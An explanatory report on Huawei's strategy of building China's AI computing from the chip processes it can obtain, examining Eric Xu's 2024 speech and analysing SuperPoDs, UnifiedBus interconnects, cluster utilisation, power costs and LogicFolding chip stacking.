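# Eric Xu on building China's AI computing with the chip processes it can obtain

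## What Xu said in September 2024, and the chip limits behind it

Huawei makes telecoms equipment, phones and computer chips, and it is the main Chinese competitor of Nvidia, the American company whose processors run much of the world's AI. Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) is Huawei's deputy chairman and one of the executives who take turns as rotating chairman. He was rotating chairman on 19 September 2024, when he opened Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai, with a speech on AI strategy. In a few paragraphs on chips, he said that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time. He said it therefore had to build its AI computing on the manufacturing processes it could obtain and make up the missing capacity through the design of whole systems.

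### Process nodes

A chip does arithmetic with transistors, microscopic switches on a piece of silicon. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, fits more transistors into the same area and lets chips use less energy per operation. Nodes are named in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The number once referred to a physical dimension of the transistor and is now mostly a label, but a smaller number still means a newer node.

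AI work consists largely of an enormous number of multiplications, so a processor's speed depends on how many arithmetic units can run at once. A designer limited to an older node can fit fewer units on a chip of a given size, which makes the chip slower. A larger chip holds more units, but it costs more and is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it. Raising the clock speed helps a little, but power consumption then climbs faster than performance.

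Chipmakers print their patterns with light, a step called lithography. The most advanced nodes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines. A factory without EUV machines can still reach about 7 nm, and with difficulty go somewhat further, by exposing the same layer several times on older equipment. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error.

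### Export controls on Huawei up to 2024

Huawei designs chips, but it long relied on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading foundry (a company that makes chips for other firms), to make its advanced ones. American export controls ended that arrangement in stages. The timeline in Caixin Global's *Huawei Will Leverage Available Chip Tech in Bid for Self-Reliance* (2024) begins in May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List and American firms began to need a special licence to sell it advanced chips. A year later the department required foreign chipmakers that use American equipment, including TSMC, to get approval before shipping to Huawei. Huawei might still have bought finished chips from another designer, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, but in August 2020 the department blocked that too by extending the ban to any firm worldwide that relies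 on American chipmaking technology.

Washington also targeted chip factories inside China. The *US Restrictions Timeline*, an appendix on the publisher Springer Nature's website, records American pressure on the Netherlands in January 2020 to stop ASML from selling advanced lithography tools to China. That December, the United States blacklisted SMIC, China's leading foundry and Huawei's obvious replacement for TSMC.

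From October 2022 the controls covered AI chips for all of China. *当交易遇见管制（3）* (李, 资 and 高, 2024), a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the rules of 7 October 2022 as restricting high-performance chips, the equipment to make them, and help from US citizens and residents for Chinese chipmaking. A second set of rules, on 17 October 2023, widened the scope. The controls hurt Huawei by cutting off its suppliers' access to tools, but also helped it, because Chinese AI companies lost access to Nvidia's best processors and needed another source. According to Caixin Global, Baidu, iFlytek and Meituan had begun to buy Huawei's chips by the time of the speech.

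The controls had not frozen Chinese chipmaking at its 2020 level either. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor of its own design. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the phone as Huawei's return to a 5G business that the controls had shut it out of. When Xu spoke, then, Huawei had some access to fairly advanced manufacturing and good reason to doubt that it would soon get much more.

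### The argument of the speech

Huawei's *Paving the Way for All Intelligence, and Amplifying Industrial Digitalization and Intelligence* (2024), the company's account of the conference, lists seven areas in Xu's speech, starting with computing. The others include phones, telecoms networks and self-driving cars. The trade publication Energy Monitor printed the text of the speech in English. Its passage on chips is short enough to examine claim by claim.

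Xu first argued that industry would take a long time to adopt AI and would need computing power throughout, so the supply had to last. That forecast suited Huawei, which sells computers. It was tested within months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In his 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu acknowledged that DeepSeek had found ways to train models with significantly less computing, but said that more ambitious kinds of AI would still need a massive amount. Demand has so far matched his forecast. In a September 2026 transcript on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*, he admits that Huawei falls far short of meeting domestic orders.

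Xu then predicted that the United States was unlikely to lift its restrictions on AI chips for China any time soon. A year later, the consultancy Forrester's report *Huawei Connect 2025* still described Nvidia's high-end processors and ASML's EUV machines as out of reach. By September 2026, Xu's complaint had shifted slightly. He told reporters that China could not live with sellers who offer it a chip one day and refuse the next. On-and-off permission differs somewhat from the lasting ban he had predicted, but it supports his argument about as well, because nobody can plan years of data-centre building around a licence that may lapse.

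His most important claim was that the mainland would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time", though he did not say how many years. The evidence since then mostly supports him. Two months after the speech, Bloomberg's *China’s chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* (Gao and Wu, 2024) reported that Huawei's progress had stalled. In December 2025, Singapore Management University published an assessment that China had largely exhausted its resources for making 7 nm chips, and that a breakthrough might take at least five years under current conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that measures computing trends, expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. This estimate is only indirect evidence about manufacturing, because it compares finished processors, which differ in design and memory as well as in node. More direct estimates,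 from analysts who take Chinese chips apart, have put SMIC about three years behind TSMC, but American Affairs' *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* warns that such figures can mislead.

Xu concluded from these premises that only processes the mainland can obtain will give it "sustainable" computing power, meaning a supply that will continue for many years whatever a foreign government decides. With that meaning, the conclusion is close to true by definition, since nobody can go on building with something they cannot get. In practice, Xu was telling China's AI companies not to base their plans on a relaxation of the controls, Nvidia chips stockpiled while they were on sale, or computing rented abroad. Even a process that China can obtain may not be sustainable. One that a Chinese factory can run today may depend on imported machines and spare parts,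 and stricter controls could take it away.

Xu was more hopeful about computing systems as a whole. He said AI was becoming the largest source of demand for computing and changing how engineers build computers, so Huawei could look for gains in the whole system and not only in the individual processor. The underlying idea is sound, because developers can divide the training of a large model among thousands of processors if those processors exchange data fast enough. But this doesn't by itself close the gap with Nvidia, which also links its processors into larger and larger systems and starts with better ones. To narrow the gap, Huawei has to be better at linking processors, or willing to use many more chips and much more electricity. Xu gave no figures on either point in 2024, and he acknowledged a year later that he had not elaborated on this part.

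Xu's plan was for Huawei to create a new computing architecture, developing processors, storage and networks together, and to build "supernodes" (many processors that work as one computer, which Huawei now calls SuperPoDs) and clusters of them. A reader could accept every forecast in the speech and still prefer another plan, such as spending the same money on chipmaking tools or on models that need less computing. Xu did not compare his plan with any alternative.

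### "Practically available"

The passage has two English versions. The text in Energy Monitor is evidently Huawei's own, since Xu's official restatement in 2025 repeats its key sentences almost word for word. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Rotating Chairman Xu Zhijun* is an independent translation.

| Point | Huawei's English text | Geopolitechs |
|---|---|---|
| American measures | "restrictions" | "sanctions" |
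| Their duration | "unlikely to be lifted anytime soon" | "unlikely to be lifted in the long term" |
| Cause of the lag in nodes | none given | "due to these sanctions" |
| Processes to build on | "practically available" | "that we can realistically access" |

The difference over what causes the lag changes Xu's argument. If sanctions cause it, Xu made one forecast with two consequences, and ending the sanctions would eventually undo both. In Huawei's English version, the lag is a separate fact that could also have other causes. It surely does, since SMIC was already behind TSMC before the first controls on Huawei.

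Xu probably did blame the sanctions aloud in 2024. In September 2025 China Business News' *Building the world's strongest computing power, Huawei's Xu Zhijun discusses chip progress* (2025) quoted him as blaming Huawei's limits on "the sanctions imposed by the United States". In Huawei's English text of that year's speech, the explanation for the company's lack of advanced nodes is "For reasons we all know". Huawei's English editors seem to prefer the milder phrase, and they are more likely to have dropped a cause in 2024 than Geopolitechs is to have invented one.

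The two versions agree in substance about the processes, and so does a Chinese summary in a stockbroker's note published three days after the speech. The note, *华为全联接大会召开，鸿蒙生态持续壮大* (熊, 2024), has 当前可获取的芯片制造技术, "chipmaking technology that can currently be obtained". All three phrases are about access. Xu named no node, so any figure in nanometres is the reader's inference. Nor did he say that the chips had to come from Chinese factories. In 2025 he spoke of nodes available "to the Chinese mainland", which The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025) changed to processes "available in China" and "local" chipmaking. The newspaper's reading is a fair guess about practice, since the controls have left Huawei few lawful options outside China since 2020. But Xu's wording would also cover a foreign foundry free to take Huawei's orders, as well as a Chinese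 factory that uses Dutch and Japanese machines.

The processes the phrase covers can also change. It will cover a newer node if Chinese toolmakers improve, and it may cover only an older one if the United States tightens its controls. Because almost no development in chipmaking could show it to be wrong, the phrase is a durable rule for planning but a poor prediction.

### Advice to rent computing

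Later in the speech, Xu told most companies not to buy the kind of system he had just described. He said that AI servers need more elaborate power supply and cooling than ordinary servers, and that a new generation comes out every one to two years. A company that keeps adding hardware will end up training one model on several generations at once, and the oldest machines will slow down the newest.

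He also advised most of them against training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt. The initial training takes roughly 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), each round can last months or years, and experienced staff are scarce. Many tasks also don't need a large model. In Huawei's experience, a model with 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, is enough for forecasting rain or screening drug molecules. Models above 10 billion parameters can answer questions using a company's documents or write code, and complex language tasks may need 100 billion.

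Xu recommended renting computing power from a cloud service and described Huawei's, which he said had trained a model of more than 100 billion parameters for 40 days without interruption. He had a clear sales motive, but the advice does follow from the chip argument. When good processors are scarce, a shared pool keeps more of them busy than hundreds of private server rooms would, and only a large operator can make use of a machine with thousands of processors. He argued similarly about phones, saying that users care more about the overall experience than about specifications such as process nodes.

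### Earlier and later versions

Huawei's leaders had raised the idea before 2024. In remarks from the time of the global chip shortage, reproduced by the fan site Huawei Update, Xu expected other Chinese firms to fear Huawei's fate and some of them to invest in meeting the country's demand for chips. In March 2022 Guo Ping, then also a rotating chairman, spoke of trading chip area and stacking for performance, which means using more silicon, or layering it, where transistors cannot shrink. A few months before Xu's speech, Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China had to develop AI on the assumption of limited computing power. In the transcript that accompanies Geopolitechs' *CEO of Huawei Cloud*, Zhang rejects the idea that China cannot lead without the most advanced chips, and proposes shifting work from devices to the cloud,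 where the country's networks and plentiful electricity would help. Xu focused more on the machines than Zhang did, and less on electricity.

Huawei had been working on combining chips for about five years when Xu made the approach public in his 2024 speech. In September 2025, he disclosed that research on UnifiedBus, the company's system for linking processors, began in 2019. He said Huawei concentrated on combining chips because it lacked advanced nodes.

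In that 2025 speech he summarised his argument in five points: AI needs sustainable computing power; the mainland will lag in process nodes; only nodes that are practically available can provide that power; AI demand is changing the structure of computing systems; and Huawei will build SuperPoDs and SuperClusters. The list omits his forecast about American restrictions, which had come first among the obstacles a year earlier. He was blunter with reporters the same day, and Caixin Global's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) summarised the strategy as a growing reliance on clusters of lower-performance chips. In a later interview, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, he thanked the United States for its pressure when asked about LogicFolding, Huawei's method of designing one circuit across two stacked layers of silicon,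 which developed from Guo's stacking.

Xu returned to the subject at a press roundtable during Huawei Connect on 17 September 2026, a date given in the press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). According to the transcript on 华尔街见闻, he said Chinese chips might be somewhat less advanced, but they ensure that China has chips and need not worry every day about a foreign refusal to supply them. He now called self-sufficiency along the whole semiconductor chain the only way forward. This went well beyond his position in 2024, when he had asked only that China build on what it could get. He said Huawei was supplying as many chips as it could produce, and he wanted the industry to expand faster.

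## How many weaker chips are made to work as one computer

An AI system's useful computing power is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times utilisation, the share of the theoretical speed that does useful work on a model. Export controls limit the speed of Huawei's chips, so the company uses more of them. "You use five chips? I can use ten," Xu told reporters in September 2025, according to *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* (Sun, 2025). But utilisation tends to fall as the number of chips rises.

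### Why utilisation falls

A single chip would need centuries to train a large model and could not hold it in memory, so engineers split the work among many chips. Each chip computes its share, sends results to the others, and waits for them all to finish before starting the next step. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, writes in *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026) that the time for each step is the slowest chip's calculation time plus the time needed to move the data and to synchronise.

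Adding chips shortens only the calculation. Suppose 1,000 chips need ten seconds to calculate a step and one more second to exchange results and wait. Utilisation is then at most 10/11, or 91%. With 10,000 chips the calculation takes one second, but if the exchange still takes another second, the limit drops to 50%. Ten times as many chips finish the job only 5.5 times as fast. Engineers can reduce this loss by giving the chips more text per step, or by sending one set of results while calculating the next, but both methods have limits.

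Splitting the work more finely also adds traffic between chips. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, and Liao notes that doubling each side of a matrix block increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data moved only fourfold. If each side is halved instead, a chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but still moves a quarter of the data, which is twice as much data per calculation. This is a particular problem for a company with weak chips, because it has to cut the model into more and smaller pieces.

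Some chips also sit idle because the work is uneven. Many large models are now a "mixture of experts" (MoE), which contains hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. If one expert is used more than the rest, the chip that holds it gets more work and the others wait. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu team met this problem, among others, when it trained a model with 718 billion parameters. The team also put successive layers of the model on successive chips, so later chips had nothing to do until earlier ones passed on their results. With ordinary scheduling, this waiting took up about 19% of the time, and a finer schedule cut that to 10.5%.

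Finally, links routinely break in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips. If every chip waits for all the others, one fault can hold up the whole cluster.

### SuperPoDs and SuperClusters

A model can be split across chips in several ways, which need very different amounts of communication. The table lists the main ones as Liao describes them.

| Method | What each chip gets | Communication | How far apart the chips can be |
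|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each matrix multiplication | Many times per layer | Very close |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Heavy bursts between all chips in the group | Close, with high bandwidth |
| Pipeline parallelism | A run of successive layers | Results pass to the next stage | Different racks |
| Data parallelism | Different training text | Once per training step | Different halls |

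In a conventional cluster, only the chips inside one server, typically eight, are joined by very fast links. Engineers often have to keep the two methods of splitting work that need the most communication within those eight chips. A SuperPoD extends the fast links to hundreds or thousands of chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the cloud version of Huawei's first SuperPoD, which has 384 Ascend chips in 48 servers. Two tiers of switches connect the servers, with enough capacity for all of them to send data at full speed at the same time. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the added delay is less than a microsecond.

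A SuperCluster joins many SuperPoDs through a network. Xu compared it to a cloud service, where software coordinates separate servers. The Atlas 950 SuperCluster he announced in 2025 combines 64 SuperPoDs, with more than 520,000 chips in total. The SuperPoDs communicate over Ethernet, using either the existing RoCE standard or a version of Huawei's UnifiedBus protocol. A developer would keep tensor and expert parallelism inside each SuperPoD and use the slower outer network for data parallelism, which needs the least communication.

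### A worked example

Xu said in 2025 that the planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 8,192 Ascend chips, each capable of 1 PFLOPS in the FP8 number format, for a total of about 8.2 EFLOPS. He claimed it would have 56.8 times as many processors as the NVL144, a system Nvidia planned for 2026, and 6.7 times the computing power. Those ratios imply that each Ascend chip would have roughly one-eighth of the computing power of each processor counted in the NVL144.

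Even this comparison makes Huawei look better than it should, because the 144 in the name of Nvidia's system counts dies, the separate pieces of silicon. Nvidia puts two dies in each package, and most people would call the package the chip, which makes 72 chips. One Ascend 950 has about one-seventeenth of the speed of such a package. Huawei's earlier Ascend 910C also holds two dies, but Huawei counts it as one chip. Xu's "ten for five" therefore greatly understated what he was planning.

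His figures imply that one NVL144 has about 1.2 EFLOPS. The next table fixes the utilisation of Nvidia's systems at an illustrative 40% and varies the utilisation of Huawei's.

| Huawei's utilisation | Useful EFLOPS | Compared with one NVL144 | Compared with seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.3 | 6.7 times | 0.96 times |
| 30% | 2.5 | 5.0 times | 0.72 times |
| 20% | 1.6 | 3.4 times | 0.48 times |
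| 10% | 0.8 | 1.7 times | 0.24 times |
| 6% | 0.5 | equal | 0.14 times |

The SuperPoD could waste nearly all of its theoretical speed and still match a single NVL144. But an Nvidia customer can buy seven, which together have 1,008 dies and slightly more theoretical speed than Huawei's 8,192 chips. If those seven ran at 40% utilisation, the SuperPoD would need about 42% to match them. The comparison on Xu's slide is therefore little evidence of who has the better technology. His case has to be that utilisation would fall below 40% across seven Nvidia systems, because data passing between them must use a slower network, while the SuperPoD keeps all its traffic on fast links.

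Xu's figures give this some support. He claimed 62 times the NVL144's interconnect bandwidth and 6.7 times its computing power, or about nine times as much bandwidth per unit of computing power. Some of that advantage only makes up for the extra traffic that smaller pieces create, and how much remains would have to be measured.

### UnifiedBus

Xu named two obstacles to a SuperPoD of this size, distance and speed. Copper cables carry a lot of data but can connect two cabinets at most, and the planned Atlas 950 fills 160. Optical cables reach much further but break down more often. Existing links between cabinets also offered only about a fifth of the bandwidth Huawei needed, and their shortest delay, about 3 microseconds, was 24% too long, which implies a target of roughly 2.4.

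Huawei links the chips with UnifiedBus, which consists of a protocol for exchanging data and the chips and optical parts that implement it. It detects a fault in an optical path and switches to another within about 100 nanoseconds, fast enough that running software should not be affected. Xu claimed that redesigned components made the optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their range beyond 200 metres, with a delay of 2.1 microseconds. These are company figures, but the delay is plausible, since light takes about one microsecond, nearly half of that time, to travel 200 metres through glass fibre.

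UnifiedBus also changes how a chip gets data from elsewhere. On an ordinary network, the chip sends a message and waits for software at the other end to handle it. With shared memory addressing, any processor can use an address to read or write memory anywhere in the SuperPoD directly, almost as if the memory were its own. Processors, memory and storage also connect to the bus as peers, so an NPU can start a transfer without going through a central processor.

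Liao writes that this cut a round trip from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds, a factor of roughly 500. But his starting point is TCP/IP, the internet's general-purpose protocol, while AI clusters already use a much faster method called RDMA. Light can travel out and back along only about ten metres of fibre in 100 nanoseconds, so the figure can hold only over short distances.

Huawei's other argument is that one protocol serves the whole machine. Nvidia uses NVLink for its tightly linked chips and usually InfiniBand or Ethernet beyond them. In the September 2026 transcript on 华尔街见闻, Liao says switching from NVLink to InfiniBand takes a microsecond or more, against about 150 nanoseconds for the equivalent step within UnifiedBus. Xu adds that the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVL72 falls from 1.8 terabytes per second inside the cabinet to 0.2 outside it, while UnifiedBus offers up to 0.8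 between cabinets. If he is right, Huawei has up to four times Nvidia's bandwidth between cabinets, where seven Nvidia systems would be weakest.

### Peerium and the Hi-ONE optical engine

In September 2026 Huawei named the whole design Peerium and said it could make a million processors work as one computer. Liao's paper explains the theory behind it. The old model, in which all chips calculate, exchange results and then wait together, becomes too slow at that scale because every chip must wait for the farthest one. Liao proposes nesting these steps: chips in one package exchange results and wait only for each other, then boards do the same, then racks, SuperPoDs and halls. Chips therefore wait often for close neighbours but only rarely for the whole system.

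This suits AI because engineers can keep dividing a matrix multiplication into smaller ones. Liao concedes that it doesn't suit some problems, such as tracing connections through a large irregular network, which need data from everywhere at once. He advises keeping those inside one SuperPoD. He also accepts that bandwidth falls and delay grows with distance, but he wants this to happen gradually instead of at what he calls a cliff at the edge of the cabinet. The machine is "one computer" in the sense that its parts follow common rules and use common memory addresses.

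The largest example so far has 256,000 chips. Huawei describes it on LiveNews.co.nz as a SuperCluster under deployment and testing, although Liao's paper calls it a single computer. Liao gives no measurement of how well it trains a model.

A machine of this kind needs many optical links. The Atlas 960E SuperPoD, which Huawei announced at the same event, uses a new part called Hi-ONE for them. Conventional optical modules sit at the edge of a server, so the signal must first cross the circuit board through copper, where it weakens. Hi-ONE converts the signal to light about five centimetres from the processor, a design called near-packaged optics. A rival approach puts the converter inside the processor's package, with only about five millimetres of copper, but Xu said that Huawei's choice costs nearly 40% less and that a failed converter does not ruin an expensive AI chip.

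According to Huawei (2026), 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace 48,000 conventional modules in a SuperPoD of 4,096 NPUs. Each unit carries 7.2 terabits per second, compared with 0.8 for a conventional module, so total capacity is almost the same, but the machine has far fewer parts to power and fewer that can fail. Huawei claims twice the time between faults and 99.8% availability, which would still mean about 17 hours out of service a year. Its announcement describes Hi-ONE as already mass-produced, but Liao told reporters that mass production would start soon.

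### Measurements and a simulation

The most useful measurements come from the paper by Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, who ran DeepSeek's R1 model on 256 chips of a CloudMatrix384. Each chip read prompts at 5,655 tokens per second and wrote answers at 1,943. Published results for Nvidia's H100, with the SGLang software, were 6,288 and 2,172, so the Ascend chip was about 10% slower at both jobs. Relative to its theoretical speed, however, it did about 18% more work than the H100, which is the kind of efficiency Xu's strategy needs.

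The team could assign 160 chips to writing answers and put a single expert on each of those chips' 320 dies, which depends on fast links between servers. But the comparison with Nvidia has weaknesses. Zuo and colleagues took the Nvidia results from other people's tests, which used somewhat different settings, and the H100 dates from 2022. The paper's headline speed for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens per second, is a projection that assumes perfectly balanced work. And serving a finished model on 256 chips is much easier than training one on many thousands.

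The best-documented training case is Pangu Ultra MoE. Huawei's team reached 30.0% utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 before it improved the software. Throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, or 2.4 times as many tokens with 1.5 times the chips. Utilisation therefore need not fall as a system grows if engineers remove waste faster than the extra chips add it. Much of the waste had little to do with links between chips. The largest single improvement came from reducing the time the Ascend chips spent waiting for ordinary processors to send them instructions. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further relative gain of 35% from the same line of work on a smaller model.

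The Pangu run provides little evidence about SuperPoDs, though, because the team planned it for the older Ascend 910B and had to work around links that were much slower between servers than within them. It is better evidence of the problem that UnifiedBus is supposed to solve. Using 30% in the table above would give Huawei about 70% of the useful output of seven NVL144 systems.

Huawei has published only a simulation for a very large cluster of SuperPoDs. In the September 2026 keynote, as 杨 (2026) reports in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, the company's then rotating chairman Wang Tao said that 100,000 chips in SuperPoDs of about 4,000 would achieve 2.75 times the utilisation of 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers. He also said that communication takes more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. If it took exactly 40%, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a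 2.75-fold gain to come from communication alone, communication would have to take at least 64% of the conventional cluster's time. Either Huawei's baseline must be very poor or the simulation includes other improvements. Wang gave no utilisation figure for either cluster, and eight-chip servers are a weaker baseline than Nvidia's current systems. Simulations of this kind also tend to overestimate performance. The Pangu team's simulator, for example, predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2.

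### Training by outside developers

Huawei's engineers know their own chips and can rewrite software to suit them, but other developers have had a harder time. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia for training. A month later Xu admitted that Huawei's software tools lagged behind Nvidia's, but he also blamed engineers' habits for some of the reluctance to switch.

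Software was probably a bigger problem than habits. Liao has since said that the software barriers were enormous two years ago, and that they came before any fault in the hardware. He believes that new programming languages for AI chips have nearly closed the gap. But *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study from July, found that a popular program for serving models had only some of its Nvidia features on Ascend, and that these varied from version to version.

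Developers have moved their easier work to Ascend first. They began by serving finished models, then took on post-training, which adjusts an existing model and needs much less computing than pre-training. In June 2026, James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported a run on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips that changed all of the model's parameters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes similar work on DeepSeek's V4 models on an Ascend SuperPoD, including further training of the smaller V4-Flash on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. But Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, wrote that same month that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips.

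In November, China Telecom, the state-owned carrier, released a model with 285 billion parameters from its Xing4 family. According to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), its developers pre-trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. That is as many chips as Xu planned for one Atlas 950, but spread over more than twenty of the older 384-chip SuperPoDs. The developers divided the work as Huawei designed the system to work, with frequent, detailed exchanges inside each SuperPoD and only coarse ones between them. Three software changes, tested separately, each shortened a training step by 7% to 15%. These tests used only 1,024 chips, so they don't show how much efficiency the full system lost. The run does show that an organisation other than Huawei can pre-train a large model on linked SuperPoDs.

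Wang said more than 40 models had been trained natively on Ascend, but did not separate large from small. Xu expects many more from 2027, and said that tests of training on the newer Ascend 950DT had gone well. One of them may be DeepSeek's next model, V5. In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that the company intends to train it on Ascend. DeepSeek has mostly used Ascend to serve its models, and in December 2026 it published the software it uses for that, as Chu (2026) reported in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Training V5 on Ascend would be a much harder test than post-training on 1,000 chips, and DeepSeek reportedly gave up on an earlier attempt in 2025.

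## What the approach costs in power, memory and chips

A system with several times as many chips needs more electricity, memory and silicon, however well Huawei links the chips. China can supply the electricity fairly easily, but memory is the hardest of the three to get.

### Electricity

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published in April 2025 by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared Huawei's CloudMatrix384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 processors. It estimated that each of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors had a third of the performance of one Nvidia processor, but Huawei used five times as many. Its system was therefore almost twice as fast, but it used 4.1 times the power, or 2.5 times as much per operation. The absolute figures below, from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, give ratios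 of 3.9 and 2.3.

| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| Theoretical speed (BF16 format) | 300 PFLOPS | about 180 PFLOPS |
| Total power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per trillion operations a second | 1.87 W | 0.81 W |

Some of the extra power goes to the links, since the CloudMatrix384 needs 6,912 optical modules. Nvidia announced a 256-processor machine with similar optics in 2022, but dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

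杨 reports that in September 2026, Huawei's Wang Tao said new optical parts would save more than 550 kW in a SuperPoD of 4,096 chips, about as much as an entire CloudMatrix384 uses. But according to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous one, so Huawei has to improve quickly just to keep the gap from widening.

Patel and colleagues argue that inefficiency matters little in China, which is short of chips but not power. By their count, China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has. Their argument is supported by the low cost of the extra electricity compared with the chips. Nvidia's machines would need about 243 kW to match the CloudMatrix384's theoretical speed, 316 kW less than Huawei's system uses. At an illustrative 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $220,000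 a year. The Huawei system's chips would cost $7.7 million at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a newer Ascend chip.

National supply is not a problem at present volumes either. The CloudMatrix384 uses about 1.5 kW per chip, including the rest of the system. At that rate, the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need about 2.2 GW, and the US grid has more than 1,000 GW. But there is enough electricity partly because Huawei has so few chips to power. If Huawei matched the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, using machines as efficient as the CloudMatrix384, they would need more than 40 GW, which is a lot to connect in one year, even for China.

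Power can also run short at a single site. Liao Heng told reporters in September that the power supply to a data-centre campus was one reason for building clusters of roughly 200,000 chips, according to the transcript on 华尔街见闻. At 1.5 kW per chip, the 256,000-chip cluster that Huawei is deploying would draw about 370 MW.

### LogicFolding

Better chips would reduce the power bill and the number of chips needed. In May 2026 He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, proposed what she called the Tau Scaling Law, a way to improve chips without a newer node. Tau stands for the time a step takes, from a transistor switching to a message crossing a data centre. She argues that smaller transistors helped mainly by shortening such delays, so a company that cannot shrink its transistors should shorten the delays in other ways. UnifiedBus shortens delays between chips, and LogicFolding shortens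 them within a chip.

The delay along a wire depends on its resistance multiplied by its capacitance (the charge it takes to change its voltage). Both grow with length, so halving the length of a simple wire cuts its delay to about a quarter. LogicFolding shortens the wires by stacking a circuit in two layers. Suppose the flat circuit is a rectangle two units long and one unit wide. Wires on a chip run along or across it, so the longest route between two corners is three units. Folded in half, the circuit is a square, and the longest route is two units plus a tiny vertical connection. He Tingbo's revised paper, translated into Chinese in ZeR0's *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (2026), reports wiring about 30% shorter in a representative processor core.

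Other companies already stack chips, but usually as complete blocks with relatively few connections between them. Huawei needs far more connections because it splits a single circuit between the stacked chips. It places copper contacts 1.5 micrometres apart, about twice the spacing of the chip's top layer of wires. In 南风窗's *韬定律，终于亮剑了* (2026), Liao compares these contacts to lifts between two floors and says older methods provide tens or hundreds of thousands, while Huawei's provides 5 to 10 million.

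The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor Huawei launched in September 2026. He's comparison is with the previous year's Kirin 9030 Pro, a flat chip made on the same node. Density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, which she rounds to a 55% increase, and the performance core used 41% less power for equal performance.

According to Epoch AI, the new chip ran at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts in that test, and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. Power rises roughly in proportion to clock speed and to the square of the voltage. These two changes alone would therefore cut power to (0.9/1.1)² × (2.5/2.75), or 61% of the old level, close to the 59% that Huawei measured. Folding shortens the distance signals travel, so they can still arrive on time at a lower voltage. The chip also does about 10% more work per clock cycle, which may be partly due to other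 design changes. At full voltage it can run 13% faster, but it cannot deliver the speed gain and the power saving at once.

The density figure is more favorable to the chip, because it counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Huawei also calculates it from the dimensions of a standard circuit cell, and says that such cells fill 68% of the area in its Kirin designs. Its starting figure of 155 million is well above the 113 million that Epoch AI gives for SMIC's best process in mass production, so comparisons with other companies' nodes are risky. Analysts in Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) also warned that the density calculations might be inflated. Folding does not put more transistors on a wafer, since a two-layer chip uses two pieces of silicon.

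Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until the Ascend 990, around 2030. AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips, partly because of yield, the share of chips that work. If flaws occur at random, the yield is about e^(−DA), where D is the number of flaws per unit of area and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same flaw density, 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. Both layers of a stack must work, so about half of the phone-sized stacks would work, but only about 1% of the 800-square-millimetre ones.

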